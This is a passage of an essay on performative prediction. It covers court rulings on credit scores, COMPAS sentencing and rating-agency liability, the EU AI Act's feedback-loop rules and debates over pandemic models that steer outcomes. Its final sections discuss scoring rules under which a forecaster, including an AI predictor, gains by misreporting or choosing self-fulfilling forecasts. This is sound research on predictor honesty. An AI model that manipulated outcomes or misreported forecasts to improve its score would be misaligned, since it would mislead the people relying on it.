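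| Regulator | The conditions for selling and using predictors | The combined effect of several firms | Require evidence of effects and act where no single firm can |
| Publisher, such as a journal or news outlet | How prominently a forecast appears and in what words | How readers understand it | Check its quality, report serious rivals and correct errors prominently |

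## How the law treats the defence that it was only a prediction

To sue, a borrower needs a rule that a court will apply, not a duty that only philosophers have proposed. Most of the available rules cover matters such as data protection, fair sentencing or careless statements to investors, rather than self-fulfilling predictions. Companies and public officials have still argued in court that they only made a prediction, or only took note of one. Judges have usually responded by looking at how other people used the prediction.

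### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, sells banks scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

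This is a claim of neutrality in role. The regional data protection authority rejected OQ's complaint, and she went to court. The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA's scoring was automated, but if only the bank made a decision, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA.

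In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ, the loan applicant, could not then demand a full explanation from SCHUFA, the credit agency that scored her, and the bank could not give her one because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

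Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. The judges left the German court to decide whether a German statute on scoring authorised what SCHUFA did. That court had serious doubts, because the statute regulates how companies use scores, not how they produce them.

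Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends mainly on how much weight lenders give it, as MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out. The same score could be a decision when SCHUFA sells it to a bank that nearly always follows it, but only information when the bank's loan officers often depart from it. A scoring company now has to pay attention to how its customers use its scores, because that helps determine which rules it must follow.

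In February 2025 the same court clarified what explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The judges held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. They suggested a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company pleads trade secrecy, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the competing interests.

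OQ could learn from an explanation of this kind how her payment history affects her score, but not how the score affects her chance of repaying, for example through a higher interest rate. Neither case was about whether a score can help cause the default it predicts.

### A score that the judge said made no difference

A Wisconsin judge mentioned Eric Loomis's COMPAS scores when ruling out probation. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

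Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not check the scores' accuracy because Northpointe kept its formula secret, that the scores described a group and not him, and that COMPAS improperly used gender. The judge replied that he had used the scores only to corroborate his other findings, and that the sentence would have been exactly the same without them.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let the sentence stand. It ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that includes the scores has to warn the judge about their limits:

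- Northpointe does not disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing.

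The court's limits on using scores are hard to reconcile with what it allows. Judges may treat a score as one factor in assessing whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, as long as it does not determine the answer. But in a borderline case, that assessment decides whether the offender goes to prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Even if a judge gives every score very little weight, a score will sometimes tip a close case.

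The sentencing judge said what he would have done without any scores. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue that, to show the scores had not contributed to the sentence, he needed to say what he would have done if they had been different. Suppose a judge would send a defendant to prison if the report contained a high score or no score, but would grant probation if the score were low. If the score is high, the judge can truthfully say that he would have imposed the same sentence without it, even though the defendant's freedom depends on the score.

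This criticism is right about Loomis's main complaint, that he could not check whether his scores were accurate. If they should have been low, the error might be why he did not get probation. The judge's question is a better test of whether a predictor is neutral in effect. In either case, the only direct evidence was the judge's account, which he gave after Loomis challenged the sentence.

The Supreme Court accepted the use of gender because it makes the scores more accurate. Men reoffend more than women on average, so a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both. The same reasoning would justify using the tool in Khosrowi and van Basshuysen's hypothetical history, where being male predicts reoffending only because earlier judges sent more men to prison.

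The justices knew that prison can affect reoffending. Near the start of their opinion, they cite an American Bar Association warning that placing low-risk offenders with higher-risk ones may make the low-risk offenders more likely to reoffend. But they did not include this among the warnings that judges must receive, so a judge would not learn from those warnings that a prison sentence might help a high score come true.

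The case did not test Northpointe's responsibility, because the company was not a party. It asked to submit a brief about COMPAS, and the court refused. Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the refusal a mistake. She recalled that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS works and received few answers.

### Ratings as opinions

Credit rating agencies have relied on this defence for longer than most. They grade investments by how likely each is to pay what it promises. When investors sue over an inaccurate rating, the agencies argue that it was only a predictive opinion. In the United States, they also argue that the constitution protects ratings as free speech, and they have called ratings "the world's shortest editorials".

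American courts have only partly accepted the defence that a rating was just a prediction. De Bruyne (2016) explains in *Liability of credit rating agencies* that a rating published to the world can receive strong protection, so that the agency is liable only if it knew the rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An agency has less protection if it rates a product for a small group of investors or helped to design the product. In one case, a court agreed with California's public pension fund that Moody's ratings of some investments were statements about their financial health at the time, as well as predictions of their future value.

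An Australian case went further. In 2006 the bank ABN Amro invented a product called a CPDO, in effect a bet of up to 15 times the money invested on two indices of corporate credit risk. The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) would rate it AAA only if it failed in fewer than 0.728% of simulations.

S&P's modelling depended on the indices' volatility, or how much they tended to fluctuate. ABN Amro told S&P that this had averaged 15%, but the true figure was about 28%, which S&P could easily have calculated. S&P also assumed that credit spreads, the market's price for bearing credit risk, would stay low for one year before rising. If it had assumed two years, the product would have missed the AAA standard. By the time S&P rated the version that local councils bought, its staff had realised that 15% was too low. They treated that version as a copy of an earlier one and gave it AAA without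 modelling it.

Thirteen councils in New South Wales bought about A$16 million of these notes from a dealer called LGFS. In October 2008 they got back less than 10% of their money.

In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012), the Federal Court of Australia found that S&P had been negligent and had misled investors. The judge, Jayne Jagot, accepted that a rating is an opinion, but held that an expert agency that gives one also implies that it has reasonable grounds and has taken reasonable care. She found that S&P knew neither was true. She divided the councils' losses equally among S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS.

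S&P's disclaimers did not protect it. According to De Bruyne, the court reasoned that issuers pay for ratings because investors depend on them, so telling investors not to use the ratings contradicts that purpose. A disclaimer could make clear that S&P was not advising anyone to buy the notes, but it could not excuse S&P from taking care. Three appeal judges upheld the findings against S&P in 2014. The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015) describes the original judgment as probably the first against a rating agency for negligence and misleading conduct.

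S&P had forecast that the notes would pay, but they failed because credit spreads widened in the financial crisis and stayed wide, so the rating was not self-fulfilling. The councils lost money because the rating had persuaded them to buy. S&P was liable because it had rated the notes carelessly when it knew that investors would rely on the rating.

A later rating in the same case did change what an investor did. In February 2008 S&P cut the notes to BBB+, a grade too low for LGFS to hold under its own investment policy. LGFS sold its remaining notes to its parent company and lost nearly A$16 million. The downgrade prompted the sale, but Jagot ordered S&P and ABN Amro to pay for the loss because of the original AAA rating. (Selling probably spared LGFS a bigger loss, since the notes were still worth nearly 40% of their face value.)

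The reasoning in *Bathurst* would do little to restrain a careful forecaster whose prediction fulfils itself. An economist who gives a bank a 70% chance of failing, after allowing for the depositors her forecast will frighten, may have excellent grounds for that figure. Depositors who rely on it get their money out. The bank's owners and staff have a complaint, but they did not rely on the forecast.

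Other lawmakers have been more cautious about making agencies pay damages. De Bruyne writes that under a 2013 EU rule, investors can claim only if an agency broke certain regulations intentionally or through gross negligence and the breach affected the rating. In 2010 the US Congress removed an exemption, making agencies liable as experts if they let issuers include ratings in the official documents for a new security. The agencies refused permission, the market for securities backed by loans froze, and a congressional committee voted the following year to remove the liability. This supports the worry that forecasters will withhold forecasts if they face too much liability, although the agencies also had an interest in making the new rule look unworkable.

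### Influence in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies before anyone has been harmed. Its definition of an AI system includes predictions, recommendations and decisions among the outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, so a company cannot escape the Act by saying that its system only predicts. But the definition determines only which systems the Act covers, and does not make anyone liable for their influence.

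The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most tools for scoring people's creditworthiness and some for assessing their risk of reoffending. Article 6(3) contains an exemption that resembles a defence of neutrality. A system on the high-risk list can avoid these duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. It must also perform one of four limited kinds of task, such as checking work that a person has already finished. Software that flags when a teacher's marks depart from her usual pattern might qualify.

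The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. Nobody in the SCHUFA case disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. A company that uses AI to score borrowers therefore could not claim the exemption even if every bank ignored its scores. Under the GDPR, the company's position does depend on how the banks use them.

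Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act comes closest to a rule about performative prediction. It applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, and requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop. An example could be a credit model that updates itself on defaults its own scores helped cause.

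A model that never updates falls outside this duty, however much it changes outcomes. If engineers retrain the model, another provision may apply, requiring developers of high-risk systems to check their training data for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs. Both rules depend on the word "bias", which the Act does not define. If a forecast of a 90% default rate leads to a default rate of 90%, a developer can say there is no bias to correct. A regulator might reply that the data are biased because earlier forecasts helped to produce them.

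Courts will not settle that argument soon. The high-risk rules were due to apply to credit scores from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as credit scores, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, 2026).

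### If another forecast would also have come true

SCHUFA and S&P both lost because other people relied on their predictions. The Wisconsin sentence stood because the judge said he had not needed the scores. None of these courts had to consider a case where a different forecast would also have come true.

Suppose a developer's starting forecast has led to a default rate of 90% in the lending district, when a lower forecast would have led to 10%. A borrower who defaults could use the GDPR to demand an explanation of her score, but an honest explanation would describe an accurate forecast. *Bathurst* would not help her much either, because the developer has reasonable grounds for forecasting 90%, and the banks relied on the forecast rather than the borrower. The AI Act might require the developer to deal with the feedback loop, but it does not specify which default rate to aim for.

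Even if a court decided that the developer owed borrowers a duty, each borrower would have to prove that the forecast caused her own default, generally by showing in English and American civil cases that this is more likely than not. In this district, 900 of every 1,000 borrowers default. Assuming that 100 of them would have defaulted under either forecast, the other 800 would have repaid under the lower one. The chance that any one defaulter would have repaid is therefore about 89%, which might be enough, although some courts are reluctant to decide a case on statistics alone.

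Borrowers in the district where only a forecast of 75% comes true would have a weaker case. Pricing loans by the forecast causes 260 of the 750 defaults per 1,000 loans there, so the chance that it caused any one default is only about 35%. On those figures, every borrower who sued would lose. A regulator could act on the total without identifying which defaults the pricing caused, but it would need legal authority to tell the banks which default rate to aim for. Neither the GDPR's rule on automated decisions nor the AI Act's rule on feedback loops clearly provides that authority.

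## Whether predictors may choose the outcome

Suppose the developer in the lending district learns that the same market could have either 100 or 900 defaults per 1,000 loans. If she keeps fitting her model to the latest data, chance events will determine which rate occurs. She could instead give the banks a forecast chosen to reduce defaults, but that forecast would depart from her data, and nobody has authorised her to decide how the district's borrowers should fare.

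If the claim of neutrality is false, a forecaster must either ignore her influence and leave the outcome to accident, or use it and decide for other people. Few would object if the developer chose the lower default rate, but the dilemma is harder when people disagree about which outcome is better, as they did over lockdowns. Since 2021, philosophers of science have debated it using the models epidemiologists built to project the spread of COVID-19.

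### A model that changed the epidemic it described

In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published Report 9, which projected the course of the epidemic under different policies. One graph showed that demand for critical care beds would far exceed supply, even with the milder measures then under discussion. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (2021), by the philosophers van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, describes how the model may have changed the epidemic in Britain.

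The Imperial paper may have changed the advice that ministers received. SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, at first listed possible measures without saying which goals ministers should pursue. Later it endorsed a goal but left them to choose among several measures. On 18 March, two days after first discussing the paper, it told them that schools had to close immediately. The model also affected policy. The government changed its strategy on 16 March and within days introduced almost all of the measures the Imperial team had recommended.

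Publicity about the projections may also have changed people's behaviour directly, though van Basshuysen and colleagues consider this more speculative. In many places people cut their contacts before governments told them to, but they could have been reacting to news of rising infections rather than to any model.

*Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* lists the model among influential ones that wildly exaggerated deaths and hospital admissions. But the model's most pessimistic projection assumed that the government would do nothing, when in fact it did a great deal. It would be fairer to compare events with the projection for the measures that ministers actually took. Even that comparison is limited, because Report 9 did not allow for people changing their behaviour voluntarily.

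In *Performative Paternalism*, Ortmann points out that this defence is open to abuse. The maker of any bad model could say that its forecast would have come true if people had not reacted to it, and this would be hard to disprove. Whether a forecast came true is therefore poor evidence of whether it influenced people.

### Counting good effects afterwards

The more a model changes policy and behaviour, the worse its forecasts look and the less suitable it seems as a guide to policy. Van Basshuysen and colleagues therefore propose judging models on their effects as well as their accuracy. They compare the modeller to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he goes on smoking, drinking and avoiding exercise. If the patient changes his habits and lives, nobody thinks less of the doctor.

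Under the proposal, a model's influence should have "an evaluative, but not a prescriptive, role". People may praise or criticise a model's effects once they have happened, but modellers may not build, choose or use a model in order to produce them. Deceitfully adjusting a model to steer the public would bring in the modellers' own values and damage the model's credibility.

The argument assumes that science should serve society in ways that go beyond accuracy, and that people can reward an effect afterwards without encouraging anyone to aim at it beforehand. The second assumption is the weak one. If colleagues praise a modeller because her alarming forecast kept people at home, she has a reason to publish another alarming forecast.

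Ortmann notes that the doctor doesn't fit the restriction either, because she warns the patient in the hope of changing the patient's habits. He also doubts that a modeller who expects to influence events can honestly set that expectation aside until afterwards. If she knows her forecast is likely to fulfil itself, she misleads people by presenting the outcome as inevitable, even if she never wanted to steer them.

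### Whether influence can be a legitimate purpose

In 2022 the philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard replied that performativity "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". Van Basshuysen (2023), in *Austinian model evaluation*, sets out their reasoning before answering it. In a democracy, the public and its representatives weigh the costs and benefits of a policy, and they need models to estimate both. A modeller who builds a model to bring about a particular result has already assumed that the result is worth its costs. Scientists have no authority to make that judgement for everyone else. They would also lack reliable estimates of the costs and benefits, since their own would come from the slanted model.

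Winsberg and Harvard had worst-case scenarios in mind. In a post on the dispute, Winsberg quotes a 2021 article that claimed Imperial's first projections included scenarios that would never happen, in order to spur leaders into action. This is a more serious charge than saying that the team hoped its work would change policy, since people can hope for that and still report accurately.

Van Basshuysen agrees that exaggeration is wrong, but argues that it is wrong because it deceives people, not because the modeller wants to have an effect. To use invented figures, suppose a model shows that an unvaccinated person has an 8% chance of serious illness if half the town is vaccinated, and a 1% chance if nine-tenths are. A modeller who publishes both numbers because she wants more people vaccinated helps them weigh the risks. If she changes the 1% to 5% to persuade the last tenth, she is deceiving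 them and making the decision for them.

He also gives examples of scientists who openly aim at influence. Economists design auctions for radio spectrum and systems that match organ donors with patients so that people who follow the rules will produce a good result. They judge a design by whether it works. A rule against ever building a model for the sake of its effects would forbid this work too, so the word "never" is the weakest part of Winsberg and Harvard's argument.

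Even an honest modeller can steer people by choosing which true figures to publish. Van Basshuysen and colleagues raise the possibility that pandemic models drew attention away from economic and psychological harm by concentrating on deaths and critical care beds. If so, the comparison of harms and benefits would be lopsided even if the modellers believed every number they published.

The premise about authority also needs more support. *Performative Power in Science* objects that Winsberg and Harvard do not explain why scientists lack legitimacy, and that election is not the only way to get it. That is true, but an unelected official usually has some other mandate, such as a law that defines the job, while an epidemiologist who publishes a projection may have none. Winsberg and Harvard later considered how modellers should manage the value judgements in their work in *Scientific Models and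 Decision-Making*, and raised public participation as one possibility.

### Leaving the modeller's preferences out

In 2023, Donal Khosrowi, one of van Basshuysen's 2021 co-authors, proposed a stricter rule that he calls orthogonality. As Ortmann quotes it, modellers' choices should be "robust over changes in their views on the desirability of certain social outcomes". Under this rule, an epidemiologist who favours a strict lockdown should build the same model she would if she opposed one. Khosrowi suggests designing institutions that separate the modellers' work from that of the officials who judge which outcome is desirable.

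Other people can partly check whether a modeller followed the rule by asking whether a competent modeller with the opposite politics would have made the same choices. This gives the rule an advantage over a general appeal to honesty. The rule also allows a model to have large effects, as long as its maker's preferences did not determine which effects it has.

The rule against choosing the outcome assumes that modellers can settle technical questions on technical grounds, and that somebody suitable will decide the rest. Both assumptions can fail in the lending district. Suppose the evidence gives a developer no reason to prefer data that lead to 10% defaults over data that lead to 90%. She can obey the rule by following her profession's usual practice, but if that practice leads to 90%, she will knowingly help to cause 800 extra defaults per 1,000 loans. Reporting both possibilities to a regulator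 would help only if the regulator could act on the report.

Ortmann thinks the rule encourages modellers to ignore effects they can foresee. He adds that putting accuracy and simplicity ahead of people's welfare is itself a value judgement, and a questionable one. According to Ortmann, Khosrowi concedes that orthogonality is more an aspiration than a solution.

### Four wrongs of covert steering

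The dispute had so far left it unclear exactly what is wrong with steering people by forecasts. Ortmann separates four wrongs. All of them apply to the economist who gives a bank a 30% chance of failing but announces 5% to keep depositors calm:

- **She conceals what she is doing.** Depositors think she is informing them, when she is trying to stop them from withdrawing their money. Ortmann calls this act obfuscation.
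- **She takes over someone else's job.** A central bank may have a mandate to influence expectations about inflation, but she has no mandate to influence depositors. This is act appropriation.
- **She misdescribes the bank.** People who rely on her figure will misjudge their risk. This is target obfuscation.
- **She imposes an outcome that some people may not want.** The bank's owners benefit if depositors stay, but a depositor who stays may lose his savings if the bank fails anyway. Ortmann files this under target outcome.

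Together they make her forecast paternalistic. She decides for other people, without their consent and supposedly for their own good.

Ortmann does not conclude that all deliberate influence is wrong. A doctor has her patient's consent, and an auction designer can work openly for a government, so neither need commit any of the four wrongs. An auction works even when all the bidders know what its designer wanted, but many forecasts can't steer people openly. If the economist announced that she was saying 5% to keep everyone calm, few depositors would stay calm.

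### Building the influence into the model

A forecaster might hope to avoid the choice by including people's reactions to her forecast in her model, which economists call endogenising the influence. The pollster in the invented election did this when he published 56⅔%, the only forecast that would come true. Van Basshuysen and colleagues find this less troubling than building a model to achieve some effect, because the modeller is only trying to be accurate.

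An example from medicine shows how such accuracy can lead to harm. In *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes*, Sebastian Zezulka and Konstantin Genin discuss a model, based on a 1997 study from Pittsburgh, that predicts which pneumonia patients will die. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for others because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. If doctors used the model to decide whom to admit, they might send these patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

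Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die if doctors admit them and 20% die if doctors send them home. Doctors have always admitted them, so a model fitted to past records forecasts 5%. Now suppose the share of these patients that doctors admit rises steadily with the forecast, from none at a forecast of 0% to all at 20%.

| Forecast given to doctors | Share admitted | Share who die |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, from past records | 25% | 16.3% |
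| 11.4%, allowing for doctors' reactions | 57% | 11.4% |
| 20%, to get everyone admitted | 100% | 5% |

Only the forecast of 11.4% comes true, but more than twice as many patients die under it as under the forecast of 20%. Khosrowi argues more generally, and Ortmann agrees, that a modeller who puts accuracy first also chooses the outcome that comes with it. She therefore still makes that choice when she builds the forecast's influence into her model.

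Ortmann has practical objections too. Modellers may lack data on how people react, a more complicated model may be less useful, and people may react to the new model in ways it does not allow for. These objections are weaker where little depends on which forecast people see. The voters in the invented election lose nothing obvious if the pollster publishes 56⅔% instead of 60%. But the doctors in the hospital want a forecast so that they can prevent deaths, and a modeller who treats their reaction as a disturbance to correct for misunderstands what they need.

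The forecast of 20% has the best result in the table, but it is false, and a modeller who gave it would commit several of Ortmann's wrongs. Zezulka and Genin also expect this kind of steering to be self-defeating. They imagine modellers who want to help unemployed women in Graz get places on training courses. The caseworkers there reserve places for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, so the modellers label more women as moderate risk. Over time the caseworkers notice that the scores have shifted and suspect that the true risks are higher, so they start reserving the places for people labelled low risk, who are more often men.

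### Choosing when every option has effects

Ortmann nevertheless defends some choices that scientists make for others without their consent. His argument applies only where a model is already influencing what it describes, as he thinks has happened with the tragedy of the commons in climate policy. Whether a scientist in that position keeps the model, falls silent or replaces it, she affects people whose consent she can't get, so she acts paternalistically by his definition. Since she has to choose one of these options, at least one must be justified, so some paternalism is justified.

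If the premises hold, the argument shows that a scientist is not at fault merely for choosing. But it gives her little help in choosing well, because Ortmann says the right option depends on the context. It also depends on her knowing that the model already has an effect, which is uncertain in the climate case.

The weakest step in Ortmann's argument is its defence of secrecy, and its case for choosing the outcome is much stronger. A scientist could take any of the three options and tell people what she is doing and why. Ortmann sets this aside because openness is not always practical. He thinks a discussion of a report's own influence would be out of place in a summary for policymakers, but a summary usually has room for a sentence or two about it. Even if a scientist cannot avoid influencing the outcome, that doesn't mean she has to hide her influence, and concealment was the most objectionable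 part of covert steering.

### Forecasts for each possible decision

The trouble in the hospital came from giving doctors a single number for a risk that depends on what they do. The modeller could instead tell them truthfully that 5% of these patients die if admitted and 20% die if sent home. Doctors who want to save lives will admit the patients, and 5% will die. The modeller gets this result without misleading anyone, whereas with a single number she would have had to exaggerate the risk. The 20% was false as a forecast of what would happen, but it is true as a forecast of what would happen if the patients were sent home.

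Winsberg and Harvard likewise want modellers to offer projections of this kind, which leave the decision to others. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) work out when such forecasts can be correct. In their deliberately simple example of an epidemic, ministers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above one half. The outbreak is always small with distancing and always large without it.

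No single forecast can be right. If the forecaster announces an 80% chance of a large outbreak, ministers order distancing and the outbreak is small, so she should have said 0%. But if she says 0%, they do nothing and the outbreak is large, so she should have said 100%. Suppose she instead gives two forecasts, a 100% chance of a large outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Ministers choose distancing, the outbreak is small, and both forecasts are correct.

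The pair works because the forecast affects the outbreak only by affecting what ministers do. Boeken and colleagues call the target "forecast-invariant" if the probability of the outcome, given the decision, is the same whatever the forecaster announces:

P(outcome | decision, forecast) = P(outcome | decision)

They prove that if researchers know only which things in a system can influence which others, they can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists only when this condition holds.

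The condition can fail in a real epidemic. If the forecaster announces that an outbreak is certain without distancing, frightened people may stay at home before ministers decide anything. The outbreak could then be small even if ministers don't order distancing, and her forecast for that case would be wrong. Van Basshuysen and colleagues thought the Imperial projections might have had this kind of direct effect on the public.

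Hidden causes can also make the outcome under a given policy correlated with the forecast. Suppose ministers have private evidence that some waves will be worse than others. After a mild forecast they impose distancing only in the worst waves, but after an alarming one they impose it in every wave. The average outbreak under distancing will then be larger after mild forecasts than after alarming ones, even though the forecast has no direct effect on infections.

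### Getting honest conditional forecasts

Even if correct conditional forecasts exist, a forecaster may have no incentive to give them. Only one decision gets made, so no one can ever test her forecast for the decision not made. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual ways of scoring forecasts, which reward honesty when forecasts have no influence, generally fail here.

Suppose hospitals have a 40% chance of running out of beds with distancing and a 90% chance without it. Ministers choose whichever option has the lower forecast risk, and they pay the forecaster more when her squared error is smaller. If she reports both risks honestly, they choose distancing and her expected error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If she claims that the risk with distancing is 95%, they decide against it, and her expected error on the correct forecast of 90% is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. She can expect to earn more by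 lying because the outcome without distancing is easier to predict, and her false forecast is never tested.

One remedy that Boeken and colleagues give is to base the forecaster's pay mainly on how well things turn out for the decision-maker, with a suitably small bonus for accuracy. She then wants ministers to choose distancing, and she has to tell the truth to collect the bonus. This works in suitable settings, but she no longer aims only at accuracy. She also has a stake in the ministers' goals, even if those goals are bad. Another remedy keeps accuracy as the aim by scoring her on an unbiased estimate of the gap between her forecast and the distribution of outcomes it induces.

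### Forecasts that people with different aims can use

People often disagree about which outcome is desirable, and Zezulka and Genin think that conditional forecasts can help them argue about it. Their main example is an Austrian system that predicts long-term unemployment. Caseworkers have a limited number of training places. Some, whom Zezulka and Genin call doves, want to help the people most in need. Others, the hawks, want to avoid wasting places on people who won't benefit.

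The usual forecast of a man's risk of long-term unemployment describes what tends to happen to people like him under the decisions that caseworkers made in the past. If the risk is high, a sympathetic caseworker may conclude that he will stay unemployed unless someone helps him, and a tougher one that he will stay unemployed whatever anyone does. The forecast supports neither conclusion, because it does not predict what would happen under a different decision.

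With invented figures for two people competing for one place, a pair of forecasts removes the ambiguity:

| Person | Risk without training | Risk with training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| Ben | 40% | 35% | 5 points |

Doves and hawks can both support giving Anna the place, because she has the greater need and will benefit more. If training lowered her risk only to 78%, they would probably disagree, but each side could see what the other wanted it to give up. They could not see this from a list of the people a dove's or a hawk's algorithm had selected.

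Zezulka and Genin say that such forecasts can serve as what political philosophers call public reasons, which people with different values can all accept as relevant to a decision. They report that in Swiss data, giving training places to the people at highest risk narrowed the gap between men and women in finding work without raising overall unemployment, because training helped high-risk people more. In that case, the two camps had less to disagree about than they thought. The finding came from modelling, though, and training may not work the same way elsewhere.

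The case depends on good estimates of what would happen under decisions that people rarely make. If a hospital has admitted every patient with asthma, its records can't show how many would have died at home. A developer would need records from hospitals with other policies, or a trial, which might be unethical. Zezulka and Genin accept that statistical methods work poorly for untried measures, but argue that newer methods make many individual estimates feasible.

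Zezulka and Genin also assume that announcing the forecasts does not alter the risks. It might, if doctors became complacent about a patient with a good forecast, or if a patient overheard a bad one and responded less well to treatment. They consider this unlikely when the person who decides on treatment doesn't give it and the forecast stays private. Those conditions fit a caseworker who refers people to a course better than a doctor who admits patients and then treats them.

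### When nobody controls the condition

Public forecasts are a harder case. Ortmann imagines an economist who announces that if 10% of a bank's customers withdraw their money, there will be a run. The statement may be true and well supported. But no single customer decides whether 10% will withdraw, so each has to guess what the others will do. Hearing an economist talk about a run gives them all a reason to expect one, and the announcement could start a run even though the economist never predicted that one would happen.

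Ortmann adds that anxious customers might now run after only 5% have withdrawn, which would make the economist's projection inadequate. But the projection would be wrong only if the economist meant that withdrawals below 10% are safe. If she meant only that 10% is enough to start a run, it would still be true, since a bank that 5% can bring down will not survive 10%. This second reading is more troubling for a defender of conditional forecasts, because the projection causes the damage even though it is true.

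The epidemic has the same difficulty. A forecaster could make her projection more reliable by also making it conditional on people's behaviour, and say that there will be a large outbreak if ministers do nothing and people keep seeing each other as usual. She would then not be wrong if fear of the outbreak kept people apart. But ministers control only what they do themselves, and nobody controls how much people see each other.

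A conditional forecast restores neutrality in role if someone with the authority to decide controls the condition and knows what would follow from each option, and if those consequences do not depend on what the forecaster announced. A judge choosing between prison and probation can be in that position. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen warn that a high risk score can come true because the defendant goes to prison. A separate forecast for each sentence would let the judge see that danger. The forecasts will still affect what happens to defendants, and the developer's values will influence which options and harms they cover. But the judge can give reasons for the sentence, including its effect on reoffending.

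Forecasters can also give up this role after preparing good conditional forecasts. The Imperial team projected the results of several policies, then wrote that suppressing the epidemic was "the only viable strategy at the current time". They may have been right to. Birch argues that in a fast-moving emergency, scientists may tell ministers what to do. But a scientist who does this has to defend the advice as a policy recommendation.

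The economist could recover some neutrality by changing what her forecast is conditional on and who hears it. She could tell the regulator in private that the bank has a 60% chance of failing without a government guarantee of its deposits and a 2% chance with one. The regulator can then decide whether to recommend the guarantee, and depositors don't hear a warning that might frighten them. If she publishes the same figures, depositors may rush to withdraw their money before anyone has time to act.

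In the lending district, a regulator with power over interest rates could use a similar pair of forecasts, one for low rates at every bank and one for high rates. Without such a regulator, each of the ten banks is in much the same position as a depositor, because it needs to know what the other nine will charge to set its own rate. A public forecast of their rates would influence those rates, and more than one such forecast could come true.

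## Whether seeking stability makes a predictor safer

Conditional forecasts avoid many of these problems when somebody controls the condition. But newspapers, lenders and AI companies also publish single forecasts to people whose reactions nobody controls. Some researchers think these organizations should at least use predictors that ignore their own influence, so that training leads to performatively stable forecasts. This could make the predictors safer or just give their makers an excuse.

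A safety property is a testable guarantee that rules out a particular harm under stated conditions. For example, a lift has a safety property if its brake will stop the car when the cable snaps with up to ten people inside. An inspector can test this by loading the lift and releasing the cable. A disclaimer, such as a sign telling passengers that they ride at their own risk, changes who is responsible for the harm but does not prevent it.

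An engineer may say "our model takes no account of its own influence" to explain why training cannot lead to a certain kind of harm, and a company may say it after a harm has happened to explain why somebody else is responsible.

### What a predictor gains by counting its influence

Developers often train predictors with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what she really believes. For example, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 30% chance, and cannot affect it, expects a squared error of 0.21 if she says 30% and 0.22 if she says 40%. But the rule doesn't guarantee honesty if the forecast affects the outcome.

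Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens when it doesn't. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the paper publishes a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

r(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

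Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true. Retraining leads to 10% from any starting forecast below 60%, and to 90% from any above it. A predictor that takes account of its influence instead compares the errors that all possible forecasts would produce. Under squared error, a forecast of 100% has the lowest error.

| Predictor | Forecast of a run | Actual chance of a run | Average squared error |
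|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence, starts below 60% | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
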